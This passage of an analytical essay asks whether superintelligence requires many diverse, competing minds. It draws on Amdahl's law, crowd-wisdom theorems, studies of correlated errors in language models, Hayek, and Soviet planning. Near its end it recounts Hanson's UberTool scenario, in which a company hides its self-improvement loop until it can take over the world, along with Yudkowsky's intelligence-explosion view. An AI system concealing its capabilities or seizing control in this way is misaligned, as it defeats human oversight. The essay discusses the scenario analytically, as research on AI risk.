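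The formula leaves out the time that coordination takes, which can make a large group slower than a smaller one. If each worker adds 3.6 seconds of coordination to this job, a thousand workers take about 6.1 hours, while three hundred take about 5.6.

Amdahl's law limits how much faster extra workers can finish a fixed job, but people with a thousand workers usually take on a bigger job instead. The part that can be shared often grows while the part that must be done in order stays about the same, so extra workers can still get more done. Corporations work this way. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI risk to newcomers, says they can do tasks far beyond any individual so long as the tasks break down into human-sized pieces. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but it could not write an operating system in one minute, however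 many people it hired.

Some of the work has to be done in order, because programmers cannot write parts that fit together until somebody has decided how they should fit. Speech is also too slow. In one minute a chief designer could convey about 2,300 bits, which is less than 300 bytes, so the staff would barely have heard what the project was. The individual programmers are much too slow as well. A company staffed by fast machines would escape the limits on communication and individual speed, though it would still have to do some things in order. The example is therefore better evidence about groups of humans than about groups in general.

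AISafety.info adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded. This thought experiment concerns the quality of thinking more than its speed.

The law counts against the civilisation claim because a faster single mind would beat a group on any task where most of the work must be done in order, as in the microchip example. Being forced to split is therefore a disadvantage, and the premise about splitting gives no reason to think that the group gains anything to make up for it. Any such reason would have to come from the premise about diversity.

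### Groups whose members are copies

Human colleagues differ from one another and can share only what they put into words. Neither has to be true of AI instances. Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* describes a collective AGI in which connected copies pass on what they learn. If one copy had built up a million tokens of notes on a task, a person would need more than 80 hours to read them aloud. The same notes are about 4 megabytes of text, which a link of 5 gigabits a second can send in under a hundredth of a second, plus the link's latency.

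Copies must still process the notes they receive in order to use them. If each of a thousand copies writes a million tokens, a copy that read everything would have to process a billion and would have little computation left for its own work. So copies would probably specialise and send one another summaries, much as people do. This is perhaps the best argument for some kind of division within a large mind, because it would hold even with unlimited bandwidth and zero latency.

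Ngo distinguished a collective AGI from a single AGI made of modules and from a network of AI services, in which systems trained for different tasks pass work to one another. Each member of a collective AGI is generally intelligent, so members can swap roles. They are also fairly alike and may start out identical.

A single AGI and a collective AGI also differ in how they are trained. A developer who trains a single AGI adjusts all its modules together towards one objective. In a collective AGI, training improves each member's own behaviour, and the members cooperate only as far as their individual incentives favour it. By this standard, the DiLoCo learners belong to one system, even though they are hundreds of miles apart, because they all work to optimise one set of parameters for one objective.

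Ngo thought that the parts of a mind work together more efficiently if they are trained together. He gave the example that a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans collaborating. This is untested, but if he is right, a society is only the best option when the brain can't be enlarged. A group can reorganise itself, though, whereas modules trained together fit together rigidly. Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, argued that human brains are hard to modify for reasons that don't apply to software, and he saw no evidence that the inside of an AGI must be hard to modify.

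Retraining a group can also go wrong in a way that retraining one system does not. Ngo cites a case from multi-agent learning research in which one agent begins to learn a new skill and gets in its teammates' way. The team's reward falls, so the agent learns to stop trying. The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which member's actions caused the group's result.

On safety, Ngo guessed that a collective AGI would be less goal-directed than an equally intelligent single one because its members might pursue different aims, though he allowed that competition among them could lead the group to behave dangerously. Wei Dai, a programmer who has long written about AI risk, asked in the comments what "safer" meant here. Ngo replied that arguments for AI risk depend on properties such as agency and unbounded goals, so an AGI with less of them is safer, other things being equal. Wei Dai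 answered that most kinds of AGI are probably unsafe, for many separate reasons, so it makes no sense to call one safer just because it is less agentic.

Ngo and Wei Dai also argued, without reaching agreement, about who has the burden of proof. Ngo thought it falls on anyone who proposes a way the world might end. Wei Dai compared this to someone before the nuclear age worrying only about bombs igniting the atmosphere, because that was the only danger anyone had worked out in detail. Wei Dai's point seems right at least about groups, since showing that a mind has to split would rule out one way disaster could happen but not the others.

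The exchange came closest to the question of copies in discussing another of Wei Dai's posts, on how AGI would bring economies of scale by making coordination easier. Ngo doubted that this would matter much. He expected AGIs to vary in intelligence far more than humans do, and thought those differences would outweigh any gains from easier coordination. He also asked how anyone could trust a single AGI with all their resources. Both objections concern whether building one vast, unified system would be wise or important, and leave open whether it is possible.

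### Separate processors and separate minds

Hobson's main objection was that the distinction between one AI and many may not reflect a real division in the world. He listed degrees of sameness between two running AIs. They might be identical down to the last bit, have the same parameters and a shared past, have the same parameters but no shared memories, and so on, down to systems with different designs. Two copies of a model that began the same task a minute ago are near the top of this list, while any two people are far down it, since they have roughly the same kind of brain but different experiences.

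He also suggested two ways to sharpen the question. One was to imagine cutting all the cables between two sets of computers and ask whether each side would still work towards goals. This tests whether the parts could be separate minds, but not whether they already are. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the halves of the brain. Each half can then do some things that the other is unaware of, but few people conclude from this that an intact brain contains two minds.

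Hobson also suggested looking for different final goals, which lead the parts to treat each other as players in a game. If one program predicts another, and the other starts acting at random to be unpredictable, they are at least partly opponents. His idea can be extended into three tests. The first is private information, which requires that a part can withhold something when another part asks for it. Having data that other parts lack is not enough, because every chip has such data in its memory at any moment. The second is separate goals, which means that two parts would prefer different outcomes even if they had all the same information.

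The third test is whether a part can refuse or defect. A chip that overheats stops cooperating, but it hasn't refused anything. To tell the difference, an experimenter could change what a part stands to gain and see whether its cooperation changes too. Here is how four cases seem to come out:

| Part of a larger system | Can withhold information | Has its own goals | Can refuse or defect |
|---|---|---|---|
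| A chip in a rack that runs one model | No | No | No |
| A DiLoCo learner | No | No | No, it can only fail |
| One of a thousand copies designing a microchip | Probably | Depends on its instructions | Probably, if its goals differ |
| An employee of a company | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Slow links explain why the learner works alone between updates, but they don't move it further down the table. The premise about splitting therefore establishes only that there are separate processors, and something else has to make them separate minds.

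The wording of a task could be enough to give the copies different goals. If a developer tells each of the thousand copies to make the whole microchip as good as possible, they want the same thing and have no reason to mislead one another. If the developer tells each copy to get the best result for its own part of the design, two copies may both want the same area of the chip. They would then have something to bargain over, even though they share every parameter and may run in the same rack.

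## Whether a diverse group beats one excellent mind

The premise about diversity is that different minds find solutions a single mind would miss, a benefit that splitting alone does not offer. Several mathematical results seem to support this premise, but they all rest on assumptions that a group of AI models may not meet.

### Averaging guesses

Suppose three people guess the weight of a 100-gram parcel as 80, 110 and 125 grams. Their average, 105, is closer to the truth than any of the three guesses. Statisticians usually score a guess by squaring its distance from the truth. The crowd's error is then 25, while the individual errors are 400, 100 and 625, or 375 on average. The squared distances of the guesses from the crowd's answer of 105 are 625, 25 and 400, or 350 on average. The crowd's error is the difference between these two averages, 375 − 350 = 25.

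This works for any set of guesses. If there are n guesses s with average c, and the truth is θ, then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem in his lecture slides and states it as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". Diversity here is the spread of the members' answers, which can't be negative, so a crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. It can easily be larger than the best member's, though. If the second person says 101 instead of 110, the crowd's answer becomes 102 and its squared error falls to 4 (342 − 338), but that person's squared error is only 1.

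Seeking out more varied guesses does not necessarily make a crowd more accurate, because the spread and the average error depend on the same guesses, so changing one usually changes the other. If the third person says 170 instead of 125, the spread quadruples to 1,400, the average error rises to 1,800, and the crowd's error rises from 25 to 400. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) accuses advocates of diversity of overlooking this dependence. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that more varied guesses give a better average only if they are, on average, just as close to the truth.

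Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in a 2007 post, *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*. The formula is true by algebra, so it would hold even if the experts' body weights were used as forecasts of the oil price. It also depends on squaring the errors. Suppose two students miss an answer by 1 and by 9 in the same direction, and each loses marks equal to the square root of the miss. They lose 1 and 3 marks, an average of 2. If both hand in the average of their answers, each misses by 5 and loses about 2.2. Yudkowsky still thought the students should talk to each other, so the benefit of talking can't come from averaging.

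Similar formulas hold for many other measures of error, so the result isn't specific to squared error. But Yudkowsky's point about talking seems right, and it matters here because people in a civilisation mostly exchange reasons, designs and tools, and seldom average numbers.

### Voting

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem, about how often a majority vote is right, in 1785. Suppose three voters each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five voters the figure is 83.7%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right just 35.2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

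Condorcet's jury theorem depends on the voters' mistakes being unrelated. If three identical copies of a model always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time, a thousand copies will do no better. One mind that is right 80% of the time would beat the majority vote of three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, but lose to that of five. So a large enough group can beat a better individual if its members don't tend to make the same mistakes, and differences between the members are one way to achieve that.

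Partly related mistakes fall in between. Suppose every pair of members has errors with correlation r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together. If the members are equally accurate and have no overall bias, the average of n members is only as good as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/r. With a correlation of 0.2, no crowd is worth more than five independent members. With a correlation of 0.8, no crowd is worth more than one and a quarter.

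### Building on one another's work

Votes and averages only combine answers a group's members already have. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled a group whose members improve on each other's solutions. Their result is widely known as "diversity trumps ability".

In their simulation, 2,000 points lie in a circle and each has a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent uses a simple rule to search for high values. An agent with the rule (1, 4, 11) looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then looks four points ahead of its current position, then eleven, and repeats these checks until none of them finds a higher value. The next agent starts from that point, and the group stops when none of its members can find a higher value.

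Hong and Page compared the ten agents that did best alone with ten chosen at random. When agents could look up to 12 points ahead, the best ten reached an average value of 92.56 and the random ten reached 94.53. When they could look up to 20 points ahead, the scores were 93.52 and 96.08. The best agents tended to have similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places. But the agents barely differed in ability, so choosing them at random sacrificed very little of it. In one run that Hong and Page describe as typical, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

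They also proved a theorem that a random group will beat an equally large group of top performers if the samples are large enough. The theorem assumes that no agent ever makes a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, that at least one agent can improve each solution short of the best, and that one agent is better on average than all the others.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem shows very little. Her counterexample showed that it needs the further assumption that no two solutions have the same value. She then illustrated the corrected version with a die whose faces represent six agents, of which Agent 1 is the best. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that contains all six agents, who by assumption always find the best solution together. If the die is rolled 10,000 times and the fifty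 best agents are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies of Agent 1, which together do no better than one copy and sometimes fail. So the theorem compares all the agents working together with one agent working alone.

The assumption that extra copies add nothing is unrealistic for people. Thompson remarks that ten copies of an algorithm might paint the same wall of a house ten times, while ten human painters would be unlikely to. The assumption doesn't describe language models well either, because their instances usually choose words partly at random and a developer can give each one a different part of a task.

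Thompson reproduced the simulation's result too, but disputed the explanation. When she chose groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades. She also noted that a simple program that checks all 2,000 points would always find the highest value. No group could do better, so the benefit of diversity in this model depends on every individual being quite limited.

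Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, still defend the model as useful if interpreted modestly. They say random groups tend to be more diverse than expert groups when good solutions are scattered, there are many possible search rules, and the groups are neither too small nor too large. They think the best team has members whose methods complement one another. This answers part of Thompson's objection, since two search rules can differ a lot in form and still cover much the same places.

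Whether diversity or ability wins seems to depend on the assumptions. Romaniega proved a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. It assumes that one member of the diverse group makes one particular solution worse, and that the group stops if two members keep undoing each other's changes. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication of Hong and Page's models, concluded that the models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability. Evidence from people is also mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes an earlier study in which diversity beat ability when participants guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

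### Settling too early

A group can also fail because its members agree too soon. In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists choosing between two treatments without knowing which is better. Each scientist tests whichever treatment currently looks better, shares the results with some colleagues, and updates on the shared results. Sometimes the better treatment does badly by chance. If everyone sees those results, everyone may stop testing it, and then no new evidence can correct the mistake. If the results spread more slowly, a few scientists will continue testing it. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections were more often right in the end, although they took longer to agree.

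*The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, by the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), recounts how researchers nearly abandoned the correct explanation for stomach ulcers. Early studies favoured the theory that excess acid caused ulcers, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. Research on bacteria nearly stopped, but a few dissenters carried on, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published decisive evidence that bacteria were responsible.

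Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that extra connections did harm mainly when the problem was hard, such as when the treatments were almost equally good and the studies were small.

The model also assumes that each scientist always tests the treatment they currently favour. A single researcher could avoid the trap by reserving a tenth of all experiments for the treatment that looks worse. Programs that learn by trial and error often do something like this. So the model shows that somebody has to keep testing unpopular ideas, but a single mind with enough patience and laboratories could do that.

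### Two tests on people

Yudkowsky cited Kasparov's 1999 victory over an online crowd as a case of one mind beating many, but the details make it harder to interpret. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part on a Microsoft website. They had 24 hours to vote on each move, and the game lasted four months and 62 moves. Four young players advised them. The most influential was 15-year-old Irina Krush, who worked closely with strong amateurs on the public discussion board.

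Kasparov later admitted that he had read that message board during the game, so he could see his opponents' plans. Late in the game, Krush's analysis of an important move did not reach voters in time, and they chose a weaker move. But the crowd could consult chess programs and spend far more hours on analysis than Kasparov could, and he said he had put more effort into this game than into any other. The crowd clearly played far better than its typical member would have, but much of its strength came from a few experts, so the game is weak evidence about whether diversity helped.

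*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports on 699 people who worked in groups of two to five on tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation between groups. The average intelligence of a group's members was only weakly related to this factor. Groups did better if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes and if nobody dominated the conversation.

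Other researchers dispute this. Bates and Gupta (2017) tested 312 people in three studies and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Credé and Howardson (2017) re-examined the published data and argued that it did not support a single general factor. Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups, found the factor again, and reported that how a group worked together predicted its performance better than its members' skill did.

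If Woolley and her colleagues are right, how a group is organised can matter more than how clever its members are, which would be good news for designers of AI societies. But their experiments compared groups with other groups, so they provide little evidence about how a good group would do against one exceptional person. The qualities the researchers identified also have more to do with cooperation than with differences in how people think.

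### The argument for many AIs

Singer and Garzino Demo apply much of this research to AI. They are optimistic that today's kind of language model could lead to superintelligence, but they expect major discoveries to come from teams of different models working together. This is weaker than the civilisation claim, because they say what we should expect and do not try to rule out every single-minded design. Their argument has roughly five premises:

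1. Intellectual progress usually comes from diverse groups.
2. Diverse groups succeed because they consider more hypotheses, keep rival ideas alive for longer, and let some members take risks while others check the evidence.
3. These benefits come from the structure of hard problems, so they apply to AI as well as to people.
4. AI teams would avoid most of the costs that diversity has for people, such as personal friction.
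5. A single model cannot get the same benefits by playing several roles.

To support the premise about progress, they cite the COVID-19 vaccines, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the structure of DNA. In each case, researchers tried several approaches and nobody knew in advance which would work. These are good examples of the value of trying many things. But they come from a world in which no single mind was far more capable than the rest, as does the history of new social units that Evans and his colleagues tell, so we can't infer from them how such a mind would have done.

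Singer and Garzino Demo's account of why diverse groups succeed draws on Hong and Page for the breadth of hypotheses and on Zollman for keeping rival hypotheses under study, so it shares the limits of both models. Their point about risk is newer. They say that the Wright brothers could pursue powered flight because most other engineers were more conservative. A researcher who cares most about being right will avoid long shots, and one who favours long shots will usually be wrong. This is difficult for one person to resolve but seems less difficult for software, because a developer can run a cautious instance and a bold instance of the same model.

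Petter Holme, who studies networks, has doubts about extending the argument from people to AI. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly reply to an essay by Evans and colleagues, he says that groups also have mechanisms of collective stupidity. His examples are the public debate about AI and the diminishing returns of academic science. He suggests that collective intelligence may have brought humanity to its present knowledge, and that collective stupidity may now roughly cancel it out. If so, a society of AIs trained on that knowledge might get stuck where we are. Holme gives no measurements to support this. He also admits that his argument relies on a comparison with human society, and suggests that everyone stop building arguments on such comparisons until someone works out which account is true.

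AI teams would probably avoid personal friction, as the fourth premise says. But their members would still have to read one another's work, and the team would still have the large burden of deciding whose answer to trust.

The fifth premise is the most important for the civilisation claim, and Singer and Garzino Demo seem to take back part of it. They argue that a model which criticises its own work will usually miss the same things twice, because the critic has the same gaps in its training. They also reject "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts, since developers train all the parts together towards one objective. But they list three ways to make AI agents diverse. A developer can make the agents' word choice more random, instruct them to take different perspectives, such as an economist's and a political theorist's, or build them from different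 models. Only the last requires more than one model. Singer and Garzino Demo even say that agents with different perspectives can gain the benefits of diversity while sharing one underlying model.

Both statements can be true if different instructions change how a model approaches a problem but can't supply knowledge it lacks. The argument for using different models is then narrower, because a group needs them only for the mistakes that instructions and randomness can't remove.

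### Many attempts by one model

Defenders of the single-agent view can therefore reply that one model could produce many varied attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.1)^n$$

which comes to 65% for ten attempts and 99.5% for fifty. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, because it lacks some fact or always makes the same wrong assumption, a million attempts won't help. A different model might solve that problem on its first try.

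Keeping the best of several separate attempts is sometimes better than having each attempt build on the last. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, tested both methods in simulations and with human participants. The better method depended on the problem's complexity and the individuals' skill. Instances of one model could use either method. They could also take turns, as Hong and Page's agents do, if their instructions made them search differently from one another.

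Whether the attempts at a problem come from one model or many, there must be a way to pick out the good one. This is easy if a computer can check the answer, as it can for a formal mathematical proof. Many questions have no such check, and the obvious substitute is a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and for 98.4% of the questions at least one of them gave the right answer. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

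### How often models make the same mistakes

Whether the Colombian result is typical depends on how closely the errors of different models coincide. The largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions and matched CVs to jobs. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for company, size and design. If that trend continues, models will become less useful for checking one another as they improve.

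The same problem appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. By the formula for correlated errors, even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth only about 1.3 independent forecasters. A human crowd with a correlation of 0.2 could be worth five, so today's models gain less than people do from forecasting as a group.

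Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested both copies of one model and mixtures of different models. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions whose answers people can only estimate roughly. Averaging thirty answers from the same model typically reduced the error by just 1.7%. Averaging thirty answers that were independent and unbiased on each question would have reduced it by at least 74%. Averaging the copies helped so little because their answers to each question varied randomly around the same wrong number. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be worth about 1.65.

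Mixing different models helped only slightly. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than for teams of copies of a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Letting the copies debate reduced their disagreement by 93% but did not change the shared error. All of these models were small compared with the leading systems, but Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that larger models would share more errors.

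Some measurements show less agreement. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two most accurate systems were a Claude model and a Gemini model, and their errors across 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, compared with an average of 0.90 among eight other models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between different versions of Gemini, but just 0.07 between a leading model and one with publicly available parameters. So some models do make nearly unrelated errors. But the publicly available models were also less accurate on that test, and a group gains little from a member that is often wrong, even if its errors are independent.

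Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a preprint from the company KAIKAKU, measured how much a group of models could improve on its best member by choosing among the models' answers. No method of choosing can get a question right if every model got it wrong. On a set of difficult questions, the best of 15 models scored 85%, but at least one model was right on 97% of the questions, so a group could in principle gain 12 percentage points. Part of that gap may be luck, since the best model might also have got more questions right with 15 tries. On an easier set, the gap was about 4 points, and the four methods Chen tried for predicting which model to trust on each question closed almost none of it.

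Chen also found that when models were equally good, a mixed group did better than repeated answers from one of them. This is the clearest support for the diversity premise in these measurements, and it matches what Condorcet's theorem would predict. It supports using different models when none is clearly better than the rest, but it does not show that an excellent model needs a society of other models.

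Developers could probably make models that differ more than today's do. Singer and Garzino Demo suggest training them on different data and using different designs, such as systems that combine neural networks with formal logic. But models that approach problems differently need not have different goals, and if a developer rewarded them only for a shared result, they would have no incentive to compete.

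## Whether competition and trade are needed

Models can differ without having different goals, so the premise about competition needs a separate argument. The best candidate comes from economics. Human societies coordinate much of their work through markets, in which firms compete for customers, and attempts to centrally plan whole economies have gone badly. If they failed because no single planner can do what competition does, a single AI might have the same limit.

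### Scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that the facts a planner would need never exist in one place. Many of them are not scientific facts. For example, a shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone by next week. Planners who work from statistics miss these facts, because statistics combine goods that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the people with this local knowledge have to make the decisions.

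That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and prices provide this information. If a tin mine closes or someone discovers a new use for tin, tin becomes more expensive. Its users then economise or switch to substitutes, which become more expensive in turn. Hardly any of these people need to know why tin became scarcer.

None of this clearly requires competing minds. Hayek thought it "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to reach the same solution as a market. Even that mind could not rethink the whole economy after every small change. It would have to give each scarce resource a number reflecting its importance to the overall plan, and adjust quantities by comparing the numbers. A very large AI would therefore probably use something like prices internally, but it could do so without buyers and sellers who want different things. It could also put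 a copy of itself in every port and let each copy make decisions about its own ships.

Facts that nobody knows yet are harder to deal with. In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek described competition as a way to discover them. People would not need competing firms if they already knew which goods were worth making, just as they would not hold a race if they knew who would win. Much of what people contribute is an ability to notice opportunities that they could not have listed in advance for a government agency.

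Hayek admitted that an economy relying on competition produces less than it would if someone could enter all the knowledge that anyone has or could acquire into a computer, but he knew of no way to do that. He also admitted that nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts in the cases that matter, because they would need to know the facts already. His evidence was that societies that relied on competition had done better than others. This supports competition among people, who have different interests and can't read one another's minds, but copies of one model may have neither problem.

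### Three jobs of competition

Competition does several jobs at once in a human economy, and a group of copies with one goal might need only some of them.

| Job | How competition does it among people | What copies with one goal would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering knowledge | Prices and sales reveal what people want and can make | Sensors, honest reports and many different trials |
| Giving incentives | Profits and losses reward effort | Very little, if they really share the goal |
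| Removing errors | Firms that choose badly lose money and close | A test they cannot influence, and a rule for dropping whatever fails it |

In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, Witt (2013) distinguishes two ways of gathering knowledge, which are using what people already know and creating new knowledge through innovation. Copies of an AI could pool what they already know by telling one another. To learn something new, they would have to try things, and they might all try the same things unless someone assigned them different approaches. Their ideas would then compete, but the copies testing them could all want the best idea to succeed.

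Hayek considered incentives secondary. He said that people mainly learn from prices what to do, not how hard to work. *Book Review* (2014), a review of Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, gives a similar account of the Soviet Union. Soviet managers had plenty of incentives, including bonuses, promotions, transfers to Moscow and the threat of a ruined career. Some of these backfired, since managers judged on quantity would rather make ten million defective products than slightly fewer excellent ones. But on the review's reading of the novel, the main problem was that materials and parts did not go where they would have been most useful.

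Shared errors are the most serious problem for a group of copies. Hayek called competition "impersonal coercion" because it changes behaviour in ways that no command could. A firm has to adopt a rival's better method or lose customers, whatever its managers believe. But if a thousand copies all wrongly believe that a method works, none of them will offer customers an alternative. Evidence that models make the same mistakes suggests that this could easily happen.

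In a market, customers' refusal to buy matters more than a rival's beliefs. A single organisation could run similar tests internally by trying several methods side by side and stopping the ones that do badly. Human organisations often keep failing projects alive, partly because people's careers depend on them. Copies of one AI would have no careers to protect, but they could still all misread the results in the same way.

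### The cost of a complete plan

Even a planner who had perfect information and made no errors would still have to calculate the best plan. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped invent linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when inputs and outputs are proportional, so that twice as much cloth makes twice as many sheets. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) asked whether a modern computer could have used this method to plan the Soviet economy.

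Suppose a planner has to choose the quantities of n goods, subject to m limits such as the available labour. For the fastest algorithms Shalizi knew of, the guaranteed number of arithmetic steps is proportional to

$$(m+n)^{3/2}\,n^{2}\,\log(1/\epsilon)$$

where ε is how far the plan may fall short of the best one. If the number of limits rises in step with the number of goods, the cost grows as n to the power 3.5. A thousand times as many goods would then take about 30 billion times as long.

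Shalizi started from an estimate that the Soviet Union made 12 million distinct products in 1983. Commercial software could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and he generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With just a thousand locations, there are 12 billion quantities to choose, and computing one plan would take about a thousand years.

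A rougher plan would save little time, because ε appears only inside a logarithm. Planners could instead calculate the best prices and let firms trade at them, but as far as Shalizi knew, that was equally hard. Fixed costs make planning harder still, because they break the assumption of proportionality, and no general method solves such problems quickly. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel even if it is nearly empty.

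These figures are sensitive to the algorithm. If the exponent were 2.5 instead of 3.5, the plan that takes a thousand years to compute would take one. More importantly, the formula depends on the number of goods and limits, not the number of minds, so a society that tried to find the best plan would need as much computation as a single planner.

Societies manage because they do not solve the whole problem. Shalizi describes a crude way to imitate them by splitting the problem into parts and ignoring most of the connections between them. A thousand separate problems with 12 million quantities each would take one second apiece. Each processor would then resemble a firm, with mismatches between their plans like the disorder of a market. Prices could partly coordinate those plans. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell in which pairs of traders approach a stable set of prices in a time that grows only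 as n squared, though the outcome depends on who trades with whom first.

A large AI would have the same reason to divide up its planning and tolerate some mismatches, but its parts could all share the same goal. It could also outperform humanity without finding the best possible plan, since the human economy doesn't find it either. Even in capitalist economies, much coordination happens inside firms. Shalizi quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars seeing firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor would see large green areas joined by red lines, because most people work inside organisations.

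Shalizi's calculation assumes that the planner has accurate data, which was unrealistic in the USSR. Factory managers had reasons to lie about what they could produce, and *Optimizing things in the USSR* quotes a researcher who complained of spending 90% of his time cleaning data. Copies of an AI that shared one goal would not need to lie to one another, although their sensors could still be wrong.

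The planner must also state an objective, and faster computers do not help with that. This means deciding how many nappies are worth one towel, and so on for every other good. Kantorovich sometimes assumed fixed proportions between goods, but somebody has to choose them. A firm can aim for profit because the market has already set its prices. This does not work for an entire economy, since money is a claim on goods that others produce and an economy gains nothing from claims on itself. Voters disagree about what they want and could never check a plan with billions of entries, and a dictator would have no real opinion about most of them.

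This difficulty mainly affects an AI that is trying to give everybody what they want. An AI whose only goal was to make as many computer chips as possible would not have to reconcile anyone's preferences. It would value tin by how many more chips the tin would let it make, though it would need a world model to work that out.

### Joining the economy or working alone

An AI that could plan alone might still do better by trading. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall argued this in posts for the Foresight Institute, which promotes advanced technologies. In *The Software of Civilization* he wrote that no person or machine has ever done a significant share of civilisation's thinking, and that Thomas Edison's biggest invention was a laboratory where hundreds of people worked on inventing. A machine that could think as well as one person would add one person's effort to AI research, so such machines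 would speed up the research significantly only when there were as many of them as human researchers.

*Singularity, part 3*, another Foresight post, illustrates this with numbers. If 30,000 people together produce a certain rate of progress, each contributes a tiny fraction, which the post gives as a coefficient of 0.00002. A lone human-level AI would therefore hardly improve by working on itself. It would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware each year, because thousands of other people would have improved the hardware in the meantime. It should stop trading only when it could match that rate of improvement on its own.

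Hall also expected most AIs to be parts of a larger network, with no motives of their own. A self-driving car, for example, needs contact with nearby cars but does not need a robot chauffeur with a personal life. He thought that by the time AIs could rival civilisation's total capacity for invention, they would be our civilisation.

Hall's argument is strong only for a single AI of roughly human ability. Developers who can copy their models might have one human-level researcher one month and thousands the next. A machine much better than any human researcher could also contribute more than one person's share.

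*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* states that an AI gains a growing lead by improving itself only if this is the fastest way to improve. If it could improve faster by making deals with others, its progress would depend on that of the wider economy.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about the same condition in a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their book of the debate opens with Hanson's thought experiment about a company called UberTool. Tools sometimes help to improve each other in a loop. For example, computers help engineers design better chips, which make better computers. UberTool plans to find a particularly good loop, keep its improvements to itself and emerge only when it can take over the world. Hanson doubted that anyone should invest. He thought progress comes from many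 pieces that people all over the economy develop and share, so a company that cut itself off would usually fall behind.

Yudkowsky wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. He held that a well-designed AI would need much less data and computation than a person, so a small group could teach it. Past a certain point, it could start an intelligence explosion by improving its own design. He thought this would probably be fast by human standards, but said his argument would still hold if it took two years.

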